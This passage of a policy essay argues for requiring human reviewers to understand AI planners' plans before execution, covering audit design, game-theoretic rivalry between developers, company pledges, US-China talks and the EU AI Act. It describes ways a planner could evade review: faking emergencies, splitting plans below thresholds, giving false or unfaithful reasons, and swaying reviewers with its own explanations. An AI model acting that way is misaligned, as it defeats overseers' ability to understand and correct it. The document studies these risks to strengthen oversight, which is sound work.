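If the planner's reasoning is too long for people to read, the panel could have a weaker model that it trusts more read it instead. The study by Roytburg and colleagues, which measured how much a strong model's unfinished reasoning helps weaker models complete a problem, suggests that this would work much better with some planners than with others:

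| Model | Problems solved | Rank for usefulness to weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

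Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models look for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and missed errors and false alarms both lowered them. When the researchers had planted the errors, the weak models scored 0.93 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning and 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's. When those two stronger models had made the mistakes themselves, the scores were 0.80 and 0.47. Those mistakes came from problems that most of the models got wrong, so harder problems may explain part of the drop. But the result fits the worry that a reviewer who catches planted flaws may miss the ones a planner makes itself.

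On graduate-level science questions, the usefulness of a model's reasoning did not predict how well weak models could check it, once the researchers controlled for its length. They think the weak models lacked the necessary factual knowledge. A panel that used a weak model to read reasoning about relays would have to make sure the model had enough factual knowledge about relays.

The study couldn't include leading closed models such as GPT-5, because their developers show outside users only summaries of the reasoning. An auditor would need the developer's permission to read the original reasoning. The measure also doesn't test whether the reasoning is faithful, since a weaker model can easily continue a chain of thought that doesn't reflect how the stronger model reached its answer.

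### Writing the rule

A company or regulator that adopted the comprehension requirement would have to write it so that an outsider could tell when somebody had broken it. The main clause might read:

Nobody may carry out a plan until two named reviewers with the stated training have shown, in a test set by independent examiners, that they understand it. If they have not done so within 30 working days, the plan is refused.

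The deadline prevents a planner's owner from keeping a plan under review until the reviewers give in. The rule should also limit how often the planner can resubmit a plan. If a flawed plan has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the planner rewrites it ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

assuming that the reviews are independent. The examiners should therefore see every earlier version and the reasons for refusing it.

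Reviewers also need protection from the planner's account of its work. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis of oversight inside AI companies by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. When an agent submits code, it explains what it did and why, and reviewers tend to accept the explanation. The rule could require reviewers to write down what they think each measure is for before they read the planner's explanation. For the relay measure, they would have to write "don't know". The auditors could then see that anything the reviewers later said about that measure might have come from the planner.

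Auditors would re-examine a sample of approved plans. If the panel approves 10,000 plans a year and misunderstands 3% of them, a random sample of 200 should contain about six misunderstood plans. But a single disastrous plan would have only a 2% chance of being in the sample, so the auditors should check every plan that could do serious harm and sample the rest. They should also check refused plans. If a second panel understood 20 out of 50 refused plans and found them sound, the first panel would be depriving the country of good plans without making it safer.

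### Emergencies and split plans

After a storm, a grid operator can't wait 30 days for approval. The rule could let a named official use an unapproved plan for, say, 48 hours, and then require the panel to review it. The official should confirm the emergency with instruments the planner doesn't control, so that the planner can't fake one. Somebody must also have the power to end the exception. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that leading AI companies' public documents name a role that can allow temporary use of a model before an audit is finished, but no role that can withdraw that permission.

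They also warn that exceptions to permissions pile up over time through decisions that each seem sensible. Auditors could publish the share of plans that use the emergency clause. If it rose from 2% in the first year to 20% in the third, the rule would be failing even if every exception had a good reason.

A planner or its owner could also avoid a strict review by filing a large plan as many small ones. For example, if only plans that could cut off more than 10,000 people need a full review, the planner could file the relay measure as 400 plans that each stay below the limit. Similarly, banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report.

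The panel could likewise treat several plans as one if they serve the same goal, change connected equipment, or depend on one another. A simple program could find many of these links by comparing equipment lists and dates. It would probably link 400 identical relay changes, but it might miss a link between the relays and a coal plant's closure two years later. A person would have to understand both plans to find that link.

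### What auditors could enforce today

Companies can already enforce the parts of the rule that concern people and permissions. They can withhold the passwords a planner would need to carry out its own plans, and record who approved each plan, when, and after what test. An auditor can check both without knowing how the planner works.

In current practice, AI agents' work is often reviewed only after they have acted. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI uses a model to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the model reviews it about 30 minutes later. People at Anthropic review roughly 30 summaries a week. Such monitoring can help a company find and undo a harmful change, but the comprehension requirement would make the agent wait to act until people understood its plan.

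Auditors can also check some rules about training, as an accident at OpenAI showed. Using a new automated system, OpenAI found violations of its policy against grading chains of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, all already released. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with this analysis. A developer can therefore break a training rule without noticing, but a search of its records can reveal this later. Auditors could check a rule against training planners on the panel's verdicts the same way.

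Outsiders are beginning to get the access they would need. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will be able to examine OpenAI's systems. Depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that such arrangements are voluntary, and that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish.

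The law gives auditors a little more to check. California requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks from using those models internally, and the European Union requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers some internal uses in which a model might get around oversight. None of these requires anyone to understand an AI system's plans. A report by the American standards agency NIST, summarised in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026), found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI systems in use.

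No auditor can yet confirm that the reasons stated in a plan are the planner's actual reasons for choosing it. OpenAI says its results with Astra underline the need for ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought. Until such methods exist, a company could forbid its planner to give false reasons, but often nobody would know when the planner broke the rule.

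## Whether rival developers and states would accept the restriction

A company that limited its AI to plans humans can fully understand could lose business to one that didn't. Suppose companies A and B both sell plans for power grids, and each must decide whether to sell only plans that the buyer's reviewers understand. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the two companies, with A's number first.

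| | B restricts itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts itself | 7, 7 | 2, 9 |
| A does not | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |

If two rival developers, A and B, both restrict their systems to plans humans can fully understand, they compete on equal terms and their customers avoid some severe blackouts. If only A does, B offers plans that look better and takes most of A's customers. If neither does, they again compete on equal terms, but some of their plans fail and the whole industry suffers.

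A gains 2 by selling opaque plans, whatever B does. If B restricts itself, A gets 9 by selling them and 7 by refusing to. If B sells them, A gets 4 by doing the same and 2 by refusing. B faces the same choice, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to drop the restriction comes mostly from the gap in capability between opaque plans and plans humans understand, so it would nearly disappear if the two were almost equally good.

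### When an agreement would hold

A and B could agree to restrict themselves, with a penalty of 5 for a company that breaks the agreement while the other complies. If *q* is the probability that somebody catches the cheat, cheating is worth 9 − 5q on average. Complying is worth 7, so it is the better choice if

9 − 5q < 7, or q > 0.4

The agreement is therefore stable if the chance of detection is above 40%. If the penalty were less than 2, however, a company would gain by cheating even if the other were certain to notice.

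Selling opaque plans remains stable too. If A expects B to ignore the agreement, A gets 2 by complying and 4 by ignoring it as well, and it pays no penalty because B isn't complying. So A needs some confidence in B. Complying is A's better choice only if it thinks the probability that B will comply is above

0.4 / q

A must think B is more than 50% likely to comply if detection is 80% likely, and more than 80% likely to comply if detection is only 50% likely.

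A government could get a better result by fining every company that sells opaque plans, whatever its rivals do. If the fine is 5 and the probability of detection, q, is above 40%, a company does better to comply even when its rival cheats, because cheating yields 4 − 5q, which is less than the 2 it gets by complying. But no authority can fine the United States or China in this way, so they would have to rely on agreements.

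Rivals that compete for years can also punish cheating by abandoning the restriction themselves. If B cheats this year, it gains 2, but if A responds by selling opaque plans from then on, B loses 3 in every later year. With these numbers, B can expect to lose more than it gains by cheating as long as the chance of the competition lasting another year stays above 40%, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence.

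The threat does not deter a rival that expects to win outright. In November 2026 President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI.) A government that believes this has little reason to fear what its rival might do later.

### A disaster that both would suffer

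Suppose each company that sells opaque plans adds a 10% chance of a disaster in which both companies would lose 10, on top of the losses already in the table. A company that drops the restriction then loses 1 on average from the added risk, so its gain falls from 2 to 1. If each company would lose 30 in the disaster, the average loss is 3, which is more than the gain of 2, so both companies do better to restrict themselves whatever the other does.

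Rivals might therefore keep the restriction even without a penalty for dropping it, but only if they believe the added risk is high enough. A company that puts the added risk at 1% instead of 10% expects to lose only 0.3 from the larger disaster, so it still drops the restriction. Among many rivals, the least worried will probably drop it first, and the others will then have to compete with that company. Each company also counts only its own losses and ignores the harm to other people.

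Better evidence could bring the estimates closer together. Christiano says in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that if the dangers he describes are real, clear experimental evidence will probably appear in advance. But people can recognise a danger and still compete. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of an AI 1,000 times smarter than people.

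### How people could stop following what AI does

The game treats the restriction as a single decision, but people might give up on understanding AI's plans gradually, without anyone deciding to. In his talk, Christiano imagines AI systems that run factories and data centres, write most code and make most trades. They have seen far more data about their fields than any person and think much faster. Today, people who deploy an AI system often have to understand it quite well, but AI could take over that job too. Eventually very few people would understand the most important fields.

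Christiano thinks this would push developers towards training AI on the results of its decisions. When people don't have time to understand a decision, they can only do what the AI recommends and see what happens. MONA is designed to avoid this kind of training.

Competition makes it harder to stop using AI plans that humans don't fully understand. Suppose a trading firm's staff need half an hour to understand each trade their AI proposes, while a rival's AI trades within a second. By the time the staff approve a trade, the opportunity has gone. The firm could either give up such trades or stop trying to understand them. Christiano makes a similar point about war and law enforcement, where decisions are fast and one side often complicates the situation on purpose. An army that waited until it understood its enemy's every move would give the enemy a reason to make those moves confusing.

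He doesn't think such a world is bad in itself. Most people already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody does. But nobody would understand the AI-run warehouse, so people would have to trust the AI systems that ran it and the other AI systems that monitored them. He agreed with an audience member that people would have a better chance of understanding AI if there were fewer systems and more human work went into deploying each one. The restriction would require that extra work, so a company that adopted it alone would have expenses its rivals didn't.

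### Whether customers and courts would reward legible plans

The restriction could also bring in money. Suppose a company that restricts itself earns an extra 1 because customers pay more for plans they understand, and a company that sells opaque plans loses an average of 1.5 in lawsuits. If B restricts itself, A now gets 8 by restricting itself and 7.5 by selling opaque plans. If B sells opaque plans, those payoffs are 3 and 2.5. A therefore does better by restricting itself whatever B does, even without an agreement. The same is true whenever the extra earnings and the lawsuit losses add up to more than 2.

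Some evidence suggests that customers would pay for reassurance. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the latest Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They say that doubts about whether AI agents are reliable, secure and trustworthy have become a barrier to their adoption. But a good track record or a guarantee might satisfy customers, and they might never ask why a plan works.

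Customers may also tire of checking AI systems' plans. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Perplexity told the American government that people who see many requests for approval start granting them without looking. Microsoft argued that AI agents should refer only uncertain or high-impact actions to people. A company whose AI systems asked for approval less often could therefore win customers from one that made sure people understood each plan.

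Liability has a different weakness. A company worth 50 billion dollars can't pay for a blackout that costs 200 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the other 150 billion. A law that made companies insure against such losses would help, because the insurer could charge more for opaque plans. Bengio and colleagues think liability and insurance could encourage safer practices, but say methods for pricing failures by AI agents and deciding who is responsible are still at an early stage.

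### What companies have promised

What AI companies did in 2026 mostly fits the game. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic has made safety central to its public image, so if it won't accept the lone restrictor's payoff of 2, other companies probably won't either.

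The change also suggests that a company with a lead can more easily restrict itself alone, because a rival that is far behind can't take many of its customers. But a lead can also make an agreement less attractive to the leader. If A's planner is so much better that A gets 8 when neither company restricts itself, A has no reason to sign an agreement that gives it 7. A stronger planner will probably also produce more plans that nobody can follow, so the leader has the most to lose from the comprehension requirement.

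Proposals to slow down together have had a better reception. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

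Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. The game predicts this, because evaluators are a relatively small burden on a company, whereas slowing down alone could harm it a great deal. Letters and expressions of support are an even smaller burden, and they are weak evidence of what a company will do when it can gain by defecting.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, but said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A company will sometimes hold back without an agreement, but delaying one model is a much smaller sacrifice than permanently giving up every plan that people can't follow.

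At the end of September, the leaders of six big American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, which The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes as a response to concerns about AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. A company that broke it would suffer some embarrassment but no legal penalty. If that embarrassment is worth less than 2 in the game, the accord can't make restraint stable, however good the auditors are.

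Amodei's three steps and the measures in the accord could make the restriction easier to introduce, although none of them would require anyone to understand an AI system's plans. Reviewers would have more time if the industry slowed down, and auditors who already worked inside the companies could also check compliance with the restriction.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met at the White House in September 2026. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs. They still agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

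In a speech on 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to use their dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings.

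Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump had argued that regulation would help China, but the day after the meeting he announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply.

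In the most specific account of the results, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. AsiaOne, KJZZ and VOA also report no exchange of testing methods. The dialogue had therefore produced a spoken promise about military AI and a plan to discuss guardrails.

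Bessent said that the promise had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies still had to stay ahead of China's. He may be right that countries can compete to build better AI and still agree on who gives the order to attack. But the promise does put a military at a disadvantage if human decisions take time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. He also warned that unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations.

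Suppose an AI system recommends moving three ships tonight, and the commander can't see why but gives the order because the system's earlier recommendations worked. Her order would keep the promise that Bessent described, since a human was involved and made the decision, but the comprehension requirement would have forbidden it.

Differences in strength complicate any agreement between states. China has consistently refused to join three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The American government thinks it is ahead in AI, so it would probably expect to give up more than its rivals by restricting its AI planners.

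### Texts that come close to the rule

The Singapore Consensus includes a principle called legibility, which is closer to the comprehension requirement than anything Trump and Xi announced. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from auditability, which requires only that people can reconstruct what an AI agent did. Legibility also requires that people can understand how the agent planned and why it chose its tools. Developers should therefore give reviewers coherent explanations instead of bare logs of the agent's actions.

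The principle doesn't cover cases where the explanation fails. If the panel read the planner's account of the relay measure and still couldn't follow it, the Consensus would not require anyone to stop. Under its principle of human oversight, the Consensus says that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks, and it recommends relaxing the approvals for agents that prove reliable. An agent could therefore earn more freedom through a good record, even if nobody understood its plans any better than before. That is closer to the view that opaque plans are acceptable after successful trials than to the restriction.

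Relaxing approval requirements would reduce the amount of review over time, making the restriction easier for rivals to accept. Developers could begin with tasks that people can check quickly, stop checking once they had found the faults, and move on to harder tasks. But a good record doesn't rule out rare faults, and much of the commercial value may come from unusual tasks that have no record.

The Consensus has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Bengio and colleagues also find demands for explainable AI in European law, an American government framework and a Chinese one. An alliance of Chinese developers has promised to show users everything an agent does and to flag critical operations as they happen. So companies and governments that compete fiercely can agree that AI should be easier to understand. They have not agreed to give up plans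 that nobody understands, which would be a greater sacrifice, and the Consensus is not binding.

The European Union's AI Act does bind companies. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, avoid trusting it too readily, and override it or switch it off. But they can do all this without knowing why a particular recommendation is a good one. An engineer might know that the planner sets relays reliably, read its proposed setting correctly, and have the power to reject it, but still not understand why the planner chose that setting.

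Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two trained people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control. This resembles a panel's veto, but checking whether two faces match is much easier than understanding a plan for a power grid.

Companies were originally due to comply with Article 14 from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July delayed this, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as AI that helps keep the electricity supply safe. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks, such as many medical devices. The Act doesn't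 cover AI that is used only for military purposes.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, according to the White House's account of their meeting in Lima. They did not say how anyone would check this, and a leader could comply and still order a launch on the advice of an AI system she didn't understand. But the statement shows that rivals can agree on a narrow limit when a mistake would be a disaster for both, as the game with a shared disaster suggests.

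### What a rival could check from outside

An agreement needs a good chance of catching cheats, and a rival can observe compliance with some parts of the comprehension requirement much more easily than with others.

| What the rival wants to know | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Whether a product on sale acts without approval | Buy it and try it |
| Whether a company has enough reviewers | Count them from payrolls, job advertisements or interviews |
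| Whether plans wait for review | Measure how quickly the company responds to events |
| Whether the reviewers understand the plans | Test them, with the company's permission |
| Whether a second planner operates in secret | Rely on spies, leaks and whistleblowers |

Counting plans and timing changes to them can expose the crudest cheating. If a company has 200 reviewers who can each study 16 plans a day, they can study 3,200, so if it carries out 30,000 a day, most can't have had a proper review. If an army changes its plans within a minute of every surprise, either it prepared those changes in advance or nobody studied them.

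This restriction would be harder to verify than arms control agreements usually have been. Missiles are large and inspectors can count them, but satellites can't show whether a reviewer understands a plan. Inspectors would have to go inside the organizations that use the AI systems, as they would to audit a single company, but states and companies would want to hide their plans from rivals.

The two sides could handle part of this problem with a sealed record. When reviewers approve a plan, they write down their reasons, and a computer calculates a short code from the plan and the reasons. The code reveals nothing useful about the plan, but any later change to the documents would produce a different code. Each side immediately gives its codes to the other. Later, inspectors whom both sides trust choose some of the codes at random, read the documents behind them, and question the reviewers.

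Suppose one side has approved 1,000 plans, and its reviewers only pretended to understand 20 of them. If inspectors choose 50 plans at random, they have about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20, which is above the 40% needed to keep the agreement stable. But if they recognise only half of the pretences they inspect, the chance of catching the cheat falls to about 40%, and the agreement is barely stable. The inspectors also can't check plans that nobody recorded.

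Inspectors will also accuse honest reviewers by mistake. If an honest side has a probability *f* of paying the penalty anyway, complying is worth 7 − 5f instead of 7, and the condition becomes

q − f > 0.4

With detection at 64%, the agreement can survive only if *f*, the chance of a false accusation, is below 24%. This could be difficult, because honest reviewers sometimes misunderstand a plan, and a suspicious rival may not believe the mistake was honest. The sides could reduce *f* by imposing the penalty only after several failures in the same year, but that would give a cheater more time.

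Rivals could more easily verify a narrower rule, such as a ban on connecting an AI planner's computers to the equipment that carries out its plans. Inspectors could check compliance without reading the plans, though the rule wouldn't ensure that anyone understood them.

### Where the rule might come first

Infrastructure seems the most likely field to adopt the comprehension requirement. A company that owns the power lines in a region usually has no competitor there, so it won't lose customers while a panel studies the relay measure. Regulators already review its large projects and can let it recover any cost of the rule through higher prices. A blackout is costly and visible, and the engineers understand most of the equipment. The main exception is an emergency, such as a storm or cyberattack.

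A doctor is already responsible for a patient's treatment and can be sued if it goes wrong. Hospitals might therefore require her to understand a treatment plan that an AI system has written for one patient, especially if the plan is so unusual that no trial covers it. But they are unlikely to require the same for every drug, since trials give doctors a reason to trust drugs they don't fully understand.

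Armed forces have more to fear from rivals, and they are adding AI quickly. Frudd reports that in September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability, judgement and skills as the military adopts AI, but Congress had not passed them by late November. A rule that somebody must understand each plan would probably fail in missile defence, where a commander may have only minutes.

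Plans that officers write months before a war are better candidates for the restriction. Staff officers already explain such plans to their commanders, who can send them back for revision, and the time needed for review gives the enemy little advantage. An army might adopt the rule for its own protection, without needing to trust its rival to do the same, because a commander who doesn't know why a plan should work will struggle to change it when something unexpected happens.
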